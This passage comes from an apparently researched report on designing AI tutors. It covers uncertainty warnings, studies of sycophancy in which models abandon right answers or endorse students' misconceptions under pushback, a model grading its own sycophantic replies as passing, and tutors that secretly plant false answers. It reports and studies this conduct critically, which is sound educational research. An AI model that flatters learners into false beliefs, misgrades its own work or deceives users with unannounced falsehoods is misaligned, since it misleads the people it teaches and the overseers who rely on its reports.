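These figures are invented, but they suggest why a varying signal might keep its effect for longer. Each time a learner checks a claim, she also learns how useful the warnings are. If she finds a mistake every second or third time, she has a reason to heed the next warning. After looking up nineteen right answers in a row, she has learned to ignore the disclaimer, which is reasonable when checking so rarely turns up a mistake.

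If people habituate to a disclaimer, it should work at first and then wear off. If the disclaimer's main fault is that it contains no information about the claim, it should either do nothing from the beginning or make people generally more suspicious. The flight simulator experiment with the word "Verify" beside every instruction found no effect, which favours the second explanation. The results from the medical students fit either explanation. The students saw the warning for only three cases, but many had probably read the same sentence in ChatGPT for years. The warning about a cartoon fox, by contrast, was new to the pupils in Tokyo.

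To separate the two, researchers could follow learners for a term and log how often they check a claim after constant warnings and after varying ones. They would also find out whether accurate warnings lose their effect over time. That could well happen with learners who never act on a warning, because they never discover that it was justified.

### When the signal is wrong

A tutor's signal can fail by casting doubt on a right claim or by expressing confidence in a wrong one. The medical experiment shows roughly what the first kind of failure costs, because half of its hedges landed on right answers. First-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If r is the share of answers that are right, randomly placed doubt changes accuracy by

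8.4 × (1 − r) − 3.0 × r

percentage points. This is positive only if r is below 8.4 / 11.4, or about 74%. For the impersonal hedges, which cost 11.7 points on right answers and gained 15.2 on wrong ones, the limit is about 57%.

The search engine in the experiment was right half of the time, so even doubt expressed at random looked useful. If learners reacted the same way to a tutor that is right 95% of the time, first-person doubt would lower their accuracy on the hedged answers by about 2 percentage points, and impersonal doubt by about 10. People would probably react differently to a better system, and Kim and colleagues present their breakdown by right and wrong answers as exploratory. But the calculation shows why a result from an unreliable AI can't justify adding "I'm not sure" indiscriminately to a reliable one's answers.

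When a tutor gives a false reason for doubting its answer, the reason may do more lasting damage than the doubt. Steyvers and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 had to explain, in an unsure tone, why two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. Its answer was right, but to sound unsure it suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A student who read this could reject a correct answer and also pick up a misconception about collisions. Developers risk this kind of error when they simply instruct a tutor to sound less certain.

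If a tutor just states how sure it is, it is more likely to be overconfident than underconfident. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which both people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions. If learners respond to "I am certain" as the trivia participants did, they will accept almost any wrong answer the tutor says it is certain of. Signals that look more objective can also mislead people, as the agreement between two assessments did in the used-car study.

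When a tutor expresses doubt about a correct answer, pointing the learner to a good source limits the damage. A student who reads "I'm not sure" above a correct definition may reject it, but if she looks it up, she finds that it was right and has lost only two minutes. She also learns that this tutor sometimes expresses doubt without cause. When the tutor is confidently wrong, nothing prompts her to check the definition, so the error goes uncorrected.

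## How a tutor should respond when a learner challenges it

When a tutor states a mistake confidently, the learner's objection may be the only thing that exposes it. A learner who habitually questions AI output will raise such objections, some of them mistaken, and she will learn from the tutor's replies whether questioning is worth the trouble.

### Four cases

A learner's objection may be sound or unsound whether the tutor's claim is right or wrong. It is sound if it gives a real reason to doubt the claim, judged by what the learner could know at the time. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) applies a similar standard to models that change their answers, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true.

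All four combinations can arise with the student whose flashcard study gave p = 0.03. When the tutor is wrong, it has given her the earlier false definition, that p is the chance that the null hypothesis is true. When it is right, it has given her the correct definition.

| | The student's objection | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Tutor wrong, objection sound** | "The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. How can p be the chance that it's true?" | "You're right, and my definition was wrong. p is the chance of results at least this extreme *if* flashcards make no difference. I left out the 'if'." |
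| **Tutor wrong, objection unsound** | "That's wrong. Anything below 0.05 proves that flashcards work." | "My definition was wrong, but for a different reason: p is the chance of results at least this extreme if flashcards make no difference. It isn't proof. Even if they make no difference, about one study in twenty will give a p below 0.05." |
| **Tutor right, objection sound** | "My textbook calls p 'the probability that the result is due to chance'." | "That's a good reason to doubt me, but I'd keep my definition. The calculation starts by assuming that only chance is at work, so it can't show how likely that is. Does your book have a fuller definition with an 'if' in it?" |
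| **Tutor right, objection unsound** | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | "Yes. I went through it again, and the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so p can't be the chance that it's true. What made you doubt it?" |

When a learner challenges a claim, the tutor doesn't know in advance whether the claim is wrong or whether the objection is well reasoned, so it has to check each separately. A learner may object to a wrong claim for a poor reason, and a tutor that judges the claim only by that reason will keep its mistake. A learner may also have good grounds for doubting a correct claim, which the tutor will dismiss if it considers only whether the claim is correct.

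A bad reply to "Are you sure?" would be "I apologise for the confusion. You're right, there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true." The student never said that, and the reply replaces a correct definition with a common misreading. Opening with "You're right" and then explaining why she is wrong is also bad. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) often count this as sycophancy because the agreement is misleading. They count "I understand why you might think that" as mere politeness if a correction follows.

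### Why models give way

A tutor that abandons a right answer just because a student objects is being sycophantic, but agreement alone is not sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model gives the same correct answer.

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on people's approval. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and train the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer a pleasant wrong answer to an unwelcome right one, this rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and these scoring models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew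 an update to GPT-4o that was excessively agreeable, and blamed the problem on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Preference training does not seem to be the whole cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. When the models had learned only from example conversations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

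Shapira and colleagues also found little sign that models tailored their answers to whoever would read them. A user's false belief swayed four frontier models about equally whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models gave way more often when the same false claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. This suggests that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation, whoever makes them. A student who writes "my textbook says so" may therefore sway a tutor more than one who writes "I think so", even if she has misread the textbook.

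### What an agreeable chatbot did to 24 novices

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested how sycophancy affects people new to a subject. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two faulty models, each with four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per model and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. The researchers told one to go along with the student's beliefs and gave the other no such instruction, so it tended to correct them.

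| | More sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the faulty model (100% = all errors fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Working time spent over-relying on unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |
| Wrong beliefs held beforehand | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |

The students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions that contained a misconception, and relied on them about equally often. The difference came from the chatbots' replies. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the code did not have, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run.

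The effect on beliefs was subtler than the effect on performance. Students rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements was true, before and after using each chatbot. Their ratings became more accurate overall with the less sycophantic chatbot, and initially wrong beliefs improved. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct, and the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

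Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) noticed no sycophancy. Twelve of these saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only differences such as tone or formatting. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because their own questions were uninformed. Developers of AI tutors therefore can't count on learners to report sycophancy.

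The two chatbots in the experiment differed more than ordinary tutors do. One had instructions to be sycophantic, and the other had hints derived from the solutions, which gave it more information than most tutors would have. The students also had to state their hypotheses first, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

### How often models change a right answer

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggestion such as "Is it B?" (including the text of that answer). A wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about as much. The larger models' accuracy changed less. A student who already has the right idea therefore gets better answers than one who doesn't, even though a tutor is meant to help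 the student who doesn't. However, the models could reply only with a letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning before answering.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested AI tutors in six school and university subjects. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor responded, and the student pushed back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their replies to the pushback. GPT-5.2 failed most often when the student pleaded not to be told she was wrong (18.1%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when she defended herself with advanced jargon that didn't fit the problem (17.9%). When the student said her notes supported her, both failed about 16% of the time.

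The true failure rate was probably higher than 14%. Two language models graded the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed. When the researchers checked 98 replies on which the models agreed, they found ten failures that both had passed. If that share holds for the rest, the failure rate was nearer 23%. As a grader, GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 whose final label was sycophantic.

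Stronger reasoning only partly protects a tutor from being swayed by a learner's wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises in which the user suggested a wrong answer, sometimes with a plausible justification written by another model. Every model lost accuracy, and those that were best at the exercises were only slightly more robust. Learners can bring a tutor this kind of argument by pasting in another chatbot's answer.

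Models differ in which kinds of objection make them give way, so a single figure for how often a model does so can mislead. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user just questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, while Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models were 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt the user's answer when the objection named an alternative. A student who has learned to make specific objections may therefore put more pressure on her tutor than one who only writes "Are you sure?".

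### A tutor that defends its mistake

A developer could make a tutor stubborn to stop it from giving in when a learner challenges it, but it would then reject good corrections too. Shapira and colleagues tested frontier models with claims, half of which were right and would have corrected a mistake the model had made.

| | Claims adopted from the user | Claims adopted from a source described as trustworthy |
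|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the claims were correct, so a perfect judge would have adopted half. Opus 5 adopted only 27% of those from trustworthy sources, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 has the opposite fault, and must have accepted at least 56% of users' wrong claims. Counting only how often a model yields to the user hides Opus 5's fault and makes it look much better than Sonnet 5.

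Models may also discount evidence because a user presents it as her own idea. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tested four small open models by giving them evidence that could correct their mistakes. On average, Qwen3-8B corrected 54% of its mistakes when the evidence began "Here is a reference note", but only 40% when the same text began "I think". The other three models showed the same pattern. A student who has understood her textbook and explains the point in her own words deserves at least as much attention as one who copies out the page.

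*Flattery in Motion* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, found that the models were hardest to correct after they had explicitly endorsed a user's false statement. If tutors behave similarly, one that gives in to a mistaken student may then defend her mistake when she begins to doubt it.

When a tutor defends a mistake, the defence may do more damage than the mistake itself. The student had found a good reason to doubt the claim, and a fluent defence may talk her out of that doubt. She may also conclude that her own checking is unreliable.

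### Recalculate, explain the change or look it up

When a learner challenges a calculation, the tutor's best response is usually to redo it. When users objected to arithmetic answers in Huang and Zhang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated in writing, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

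A model needs a long enough reply to reconsider its answer properly when a learner challenges it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, those figures rose to 43% and 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

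Whether challenges help overall also depends on how many of the challenged answers were right. If a is that share, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. Suppose a tutor with the same habits is right 95% of the time. If a student challenged everything it said, its accuracy would fall by nearly 11 points. But if she challenged 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, only about 61% of the challenged answers would be right, and her challenges would help. A learner with good discernment therefore gets more out of challenging a tutor, even one that sometimes gives way when it shouldn't.

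The tutor should recalculate without relying on its earlier working. Huang and Zhang showed Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer as if the model had written it, either as a bare result or with a full derivation that contained an error. Challenging the wrong answer had an effect 29 to 41 percentage points smaller when the derivation was included. A developer could have the model solve the problem in a fresh session that contains neither its old answer nor the student's objection, and compare the results. Like comparing repeated answers, this would miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

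Simply telling a model to reflect is less dependable. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers, then reconsidered. Reconsidering reversed 41% to 62% of the harmful changes, but also 28% to 33% of the beneficial ones.

If the tutor does change its answer, it should name the step that was wrong and explain how it was shown to be wrong. The student can then see whether the tutor changed its answer because of her argument, because it found another mistake, or only because she objected. A general instruction may not be enough to produce this behaviour. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the instruction had no measurable effect.

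Some disagreements, such as who first proposed a theory, can't be settled by reasoning, so the tutor and the student need to check an outside source. If a student says her notes contradict the tutor, the tutor should ask for the exact sentence, since she may have misread it or copied it down wrongly. The two can also agree beforehand what would settle the matter, such as whether the textbook's definition of p contains an "if". That gives her a way to show that the tutor is wrong, if it is. Because checking takes time, a tutor that has just confirmed a simple sum shouldn't send her to a book.

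### Does firm disagreement discourage learners?

A teacher might object that a tutor which keeps telling beginners they are wrong will drive them away. Kasneci and Kasneci take this objection seriously, citing research in which feedback sometimes harmed performance and strong correction made some learners less persistent. In the debugging experiment, one student rejected a correct explanation and then rated the chatbot as less reliable for giving it.

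If a tutor gives way to every objection, the learner can't use its agreement to judge who was right. She may also feel encouraged for the wrong reason, believing she caught a mistake that wasn't there.

A tutor can also disagree without being harsh, for example by thanking a student for checking while telling her that her conclusion is wrong. In the debugging experiment, the less sycophantic chatbot corrected students in a friendly tone, using openings such as "Great idea, but". Students did not rate it significantly lower for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, and they reported being more engaged in the task. This is some evidence against the objection, but the experiment involved 24 undergraduates who used each chatbot for 15 minutes. A discouraged twelve-year-old who hears several corrections a day might react differently.

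## Exercises in which learners look for AI errors

Learners can only challenge mistakes they notice. Mathematics teachers can help pupils practise noticing mistakes by using erroneous worked examples, which are step-by-step solutions containing a mistake for the pupil to find, explain and correct.

Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting Misconceptions*, describe how explaining errors is meant to help pupils learn. Many pupils add fractions by adding the tops and bottoms separately, and get 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8. A pupil whose answer is marked wrong learns only that it is wrong. If she has to explain why, she may notice that 2/8 equals 1/4, so adding a quarter to a quarter has apparently added nothing. The exercise makes her argue against a rule she may believe.

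Some teachers worry that pupils will pick up the mistakes they study. The exercise is also demanding, because pupils have to keep the right method in mind while working out where the wrong one differs from it.

### What flawed examples teach in mathematics

Booth, Lange and colleagues ran two classroom experiments in which students explained correct and incorrect examples alongside guided practice (*Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, 2013). Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues count this paper among the studies where incorrect examples helped correct misconceptions.

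In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle school pupils studying decimals either correct a fictional student's errors or solve equivalent problems with feedback. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the pupils who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 73rd percentile. McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) repeated the study with 390 pupils in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*. They again found no difference at first, and a week later the advantage was only 0.33 standard deviations. The second estimate is probably more reliable because the study was larger.

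Pupils in both studies preferred the ordinary problems. A school that judged the exercise by a test at the end of the lesson and a satisfaction survey would have dropped it.

Adams and colleagues also report that pupils who had corrected errors were better at judging whether their own test answers were right (0.49 standard deviations). This is the closest result to scrutiny of AI, but the test covered decimals, which the pupils had just practised, and nobody tested them on a chatbot's answers.

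Other studies found no advantage. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues gave 75 undergraduates a fractions tutor with or without erroneous examples, and the two groups gained about equally. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012) reports that adding incorrect examples to correct ones made no overall difference to the knowledge or misconceptions of 342 fourth- and fifth-graders.

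Prior knowledge may explain some of this disagreement. In an experiment by Große and Renkl, summarised by Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, university students explained correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Those who already knew a good deal learned more from the incorrect solutions, while those who knew little learned from them only when the errors were highlighted. Heemsoth and Heinze found that sixth-graders with little knowledge of fractions did better with correct examples. But both decimal studies found that incorrect examples helped weak and strong pupils about equally, perhaps because the software led pupils through each error and told them whether they had corrected it.

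Practice in explaining errors may help too. *Learning from errors* compares two groups of Chinese medical students who studied flawed examples in a statistics course. From the mid-term exam to the final, scores barely changed for the 47 students trained to explain errors (78.0 to 77.5) but fell from 74.3 to 72.5 for the 44 untrained students.

Novices in Große and Renkl's study learned nothing from errors that were not highlighted, and an AI tutor's real mistakes are not highlighted either. It would therefore make sense to show beginners where the errors are at first and have them search for errors only later.

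### A fallible peer for physics students

Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tested an "AI Peer" on 165 university physics students. They told the students to treat it as a helpful classmate that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. The AI discussed misconceptions the students had shown on a test of Newtonian mechanics, and did not voice planted ones.

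Each student in the treatment group saw a question they had got wrong, explained their reasoning and discussed it with GPT-4o over three rounds of messages. Students in the control group also explained their reasoning, but then discussed a historical physicist with the AI. Both groups started at about 51%. On a second test, the treatment group scored 73.2% and the control group 62.7%.

Six physics graduate students then graded all 822 conversations. Nearly a fifth contained at least one definitely false statement, and in 11% the AI explained the key concept inaccurately. In 6%, the student accepted the explanation and appeared to learn the concept wrongly, despite a blunt warning.

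Students did about equally well on the matching test question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or inaccurately. Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking and arguing about the concept mattered more than the quality of the explanation. A simpler possibility is that even inaccurate explanations steered students towards the right answer, because the researchers had given GPT-4o the correct option for every question. The 40% figure came from GPT-4o answering the questions without the correct options.

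The experiment doesn't show that the warning helped, because everyone in the treatment group received it. It also didn't test whether participants could find errors, and it included no later test. It is good evidence that talking through one's own mistakes with an imperfect AI can teach physics, but it provides hardly any evidence about learning to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Children whose chatbots gave false answers

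Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues used secret errors in the workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026). The 115 learners, aged 7 to 18, built chatbots by writing rules and choosing a personality, then tested and revised them. The older students could also send a reply to a second model for fact-checking, or put the same question to two models and compare the answers.

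A program running in the background graded each chatbot's settings for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it false but still fluent. Students could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on. The false answers stopped once the student improved the settings.

Afterwards, the middle and high school students rated their own awareness of hallucination 0.54 and 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale. They agreed more with statements such as "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true". These ratings don't show that secret errors helped anyone find mistakes, because the students were judging their own skill and the workshops also taught them about hallucination directly.

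The design may even have taught students that clear instructions prevent false answers. Clear instructions reliably stopped the planted errors in this system, but a real model can still hallucinate when its instructions are perfectly clear. One middle school student told their chatbot to always double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot". The student had no way to tell whether the new rule had improved the model's answers or had just raised the hidden grade and switched off the rewriting. The survey also counted confidence in designing prompts that minimise false responses as a gain.

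The 76 youngest learners, aged 7 to 9, used a version for talking toys, which *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. Each child turned a favourite toy into a chatbot that talked about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. The false answers were switched on just before a lesson on AI mistakes. In that lesson, the children played "AI Mistake Detectives", in which they looked things up in the book, repeated questions, asked the toy for explanations and noticed how confident it sounded.

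This arrangement is much easier to defend because the errors were small changes to details such as names and numbers, the right answer was in a picture book, and the lesson followed immediately. When something went wrong with a toy, the children typically corrected it, kept trying or tested it again. The study did not measure whether they got better at finding errors.

Whoever plants the errors also has to know the truth. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their method by changing "The caterpillar ate three apples", which they present as correct, to "five apples", but in the book the caterpillar eats one.

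### Medical students who changed their minds

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then worked through a practice case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them. After using the chatbot, 65 students were more accurate, 26 were less accurate and 94 showed no change.

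Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students who did neither. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but the rating is a weak test of it, because a student whom the AI had misled could correctly report that it had influenced her a great deal. It would have been better to ask whether she thought her second ranking was more accurate than her first.

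The exercise did produce good teaching material. It recorded each student's judgement before and after the AI's advice, so a teacher could show 26 of them where the advice had made their judgement worse. Hayden and colleagues recommend a faculty-led discussion of this kind. They did not report a later case testing whether the students had become better at rejecting bad advice.

### Do planted errors make people check real ones?

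None of these exercises tested whether learners got better at finding errors that nobody had planted. The nearest evidence comes from much younger children and does not involve AI. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024), 60 children aged 4 to 6 judged statements about animals. The statements were all true for half of the children and included some obviously false ones for the rest. Every child then heard that all "zorpies", which are imaginary aliens, have three eyes under their glasses, and could check up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether to believe the claim.

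Children who had heard false statements about animals checked 6.63 zorpies (fictional aliens) on average, compared with 2.17 for the other children. In a second experiment, with 62 children, checking increased with the share of false statements. The extra suspicion carried over from animals to aliens. In the simulator experiments, by contrast, trainees who had experienced one kind of aid failure did not become more careful about another.

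The children also did not start rejecting everything they were told. The claim about zorpies was true, and 57 of the 60 children in the first experiment accepted it. This is encouraging if the worry is that error exercises make learners distrustful. But checking a zorpie took one tap and gave a certain answer, while checking a definition means finding a book and understanding it. The test also came straight after the false statements, so the effect may have faded by the next day. And because the claim was true, the experiments could not show children catching a false one, so Orticio and colleagues relied on a simulation for that.

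Airport security has used planted errors for longer. Screeners look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a weapon, so the software at many checkpoints adds fake guns and knives to images of real bags. Screeners know that this happens but not when, and they find out right away whether they caught or missed a fake.

Laboratory research explains why these exercises might help. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Learners face the same problem with a good tutor, because they have less reason to keep looking when it makes few mistakes.

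Wolfe and colleagues later traced most of this effect to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. Their ability to tell targets from other objects had changed little. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback moved the threshold back. This kind of practice therefore changes response bias more than discernment. Accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer targets makes sense at an airport, where a false alarm leads to a bag search and a miss may lead to deaths, but it usually doesn't for homework.

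Results from simulated phishing are less encouraging. Many employers send staff fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that these lessons did not make people more resistant and may even have made them more likely to click. Ho and colleagues (2025) reported that in a trial at a large American health system, trained staff fell for fake emails only slightly less often than untrained staff.

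Feedback may explain part of the contrast. Screeners learn whether they caught or missed each fake threat, while employees who ignore a fake email hear nothing and may have ignored it only because they ignore most of their email. A tutor that plants errors should tell learners which errors they caught, which they missed and which correct answers they wrongly doubted.

### Located, announced and secret errors

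A tutor could use the false definition of a p-value for practice in three ways. It could point out the error and ask the learner to explain it: "The third of these five sentences about p = 0.03 is wrong. Why?" It could announce errors without saying where they are: "I'll make two deliberate mistakes tonight and show you both before we finish." Or it could give the false definition and say nothing about the error.

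**Located errors** don't make the tutor dishonest, because it never presents the false sentence as true. They are unlikely to leave the student with a false belief if she also has to write the correct definition, and they give her no reason to trust the tutor less. Their weakness is that the tutor finds the error for her, so she could become excellent at explaining marked errors and still miss unmarked ones.

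With **announced errors**, the tutor tells the learner in advance that some of its answers will be wrong, so she searches for the mistakes. The tutor tells her something false, but she has agreed to it, much as a chess player agrees to a coach who sets traps. She may start to doubt everything for the rest of the evening. To discourage this, the exercise should include plenty of right answers and count it as a mistake when she rejects one. It should also have a clear beginning and end, so that she doesn't carry the same level of suspicion into ordinary tutoring, where errors are much rarer.

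The tutor also needs an accurate record of the errors it planted. Otherwise, when a student catches a real mistake, the tutor could claim it was deliberate. A developer can prevent this by storing the list of planted errors before the session and showing it afterwards. The tutor should acknowledge that any mistake not on the list is a real one.

**Secret errors** have one strong argument in their favour. Real AI mistakes arrive unannounced, and a student who knows that she is being tested may check more carefully than she normally would. Only a secret error exercises her everyday attention. (It also measures that attention, which is a different use.)

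Planting errors can do considerable harm by leaving students with false beliefs. Suppose a tutor makes ten accidental errors with each student in a term and secretly adds 20 more. If students notice 15% of the planted errors, roughly the rate at which users of the statistics chatbot reported its errors, each student misses 17. Even if later corrections work nine times out of ten, each student keeps an average of 1.7 false beliefs, or about 50 across a class of 30. These numbers are only illustrative, but the exercise does most harm to the students who don't notice errors, and they are the ones it is meant to help.

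The planted errors also raise the number of mistakes the learner sees from ten to thirty. If she judges the tutor by its track record, as she should, she will underrate it. Once she learns that errors were secretly planted, she will also have a reason to doubt the tutor that is unrelated to hallucination, because it deliberately misled her.

Consent helps, but it removes most of the secrecy. An adult student who agrees at the start of term that her tutor may plant errors has been warned about them, even if she doesn't know when they will come. With children, a parent can agree without the child knowing. In the chatbot workshops, parents gave written consent and students gave their assent, but all students took part in the same activities regardless of consent. Permission to use a child's data in research does not cover telling her falsehoods, so a school that wants to do that should ask for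 separate permission.

Correcting errors promptly matters whether the tutor announces them or keeps them secret. Warning students beforehand is a poor substitute. Mullet (2016) notes that in research on false memories, even warning people specifically that a task can create them is not particularly effective. The correction should name the false sentence, give the true one and come before the student uses the claim for anything else. Many students in the Khanmigo trial barely opened the chat, so a tutor that saves its corrections for the end of a session will miss everyone who has already left. For a drug dose or anything else that could hurt someone, errors seem acceptable only if the tutor tells the student where they are.

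On balance, a tutor should show beginners where the errors are, and tell learners only that there are errors once they know enough to search for them. Not telling learners about the errors at all would be justified in teaching only if there were evidence that this trains something that announcing them doesn't, and no such evidence has appeared.

### Real mistakes instead of invented ones

A tutor can use the many errors language models have already made instead of inventing new ones. The feedback on the Munich statistics exam would be enough for a whole lesson in which students work out for themselves where GPT-4 went wrong.

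Real AI mistakes make more realistic exercises than invented ones. An invented error is often a single false step in an otherwise correct solution, whereas GPT-4's wrong quartiles came from a correct calculation on the wrong table. Students who practise on real mistakes learn where to look for them. The tutor also doesn't have to mislead anyone, since it can truthfully say that a model once gave the answer.

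An AI tutor's error-finding exercises should include its own mistakes, or those of the model it runs on, as well as other systems'. If students see only other systems' mistakes, they learn to be suspicious only of those systems. Seeing the tutor's own mistakes affects students more, but they could also come to trust it too little, as people did after seeing an automated aid fail to spot soldiers in photographs. Mixing in the tutor's correct answers, in realistic proportions where time allows, would give students a fairer picture of its reliability.

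A language model does not normally remember past sessions, so the developer has to keep a file of its mistakes, remove anything that identifies students, and have an expert confirm each mistake. The file shouldn't rely on user complaints. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* found that students mostly mentioned false citations and fabricated information, and suggests that this reflects which errors they can detect more than which are common. A collection built from such reports would give learners more practice on errors they already catch. Experts would have to check a random sample of ordinary replies to find the others. The file also needs regular updating, because a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

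Exercises can also use errors that the AI makes in real time, on tasks that learners can judge for themselves. Neuroscience News' *Kids Outsmart AI in Puzzle Game That Builds Critical Thinking* describes a game in which children solve visual logic puzzles and compare their answers with a chatbot's. Even when the chatbot gets the answer right, its explanation is often wrong, and children who have solved the puzzle can see that. No one has to plant errors, but the game will need harder puzzles as models improve.

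Showing learners real AI errors is not enough by itself to improve their judgement. The Estonian pupils who saw screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes showed no sign of better judgement afterwards. Someone else had found the errors, and the pupils did not practise on a mixture of right and wrong answers or find out which of their own judgements were correct.

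## How the behaviour could be trained

Language models do not reliably warn learners about the claims that need a warning, weigh objections on their merits, or set fair exercises in finding errors. A developer who wants a tutor to do these things can describe the behaviour in a public document, ask for it in a prompt, train the model on example dialogues, or score the model's answers during training and reinforce the high-scoring ones. Researchers have tried each method on part of the behaviour, mostly outside tutoring.

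### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to express beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The document treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, so a tutor that hedged everything to stay out of trouble would not meet its standard.

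The passage on reliance applies well to tutoring. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude may simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, and a student who opens a tutor has more or less said that.

The document is also relevant to planted errors. Claude may say false things when both it and the user know that they are not sincere claims, for instance because the user asked it to lie to her. But it should not create false beliefs that someone has not agreed to and would not agree to, and a company that builds on Claude may not have it deceive users with false information in ways that could harm them. By this standard, a tutor may plant errors if it announces them beforehand, but planting them secretly is at best doubtful, even if the school asks for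 it.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to acknowledge its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge "when relevant". A tutor could do this by saying only "I'm not certain", without giving a reason or a way to check, as a claim-specific warning would.

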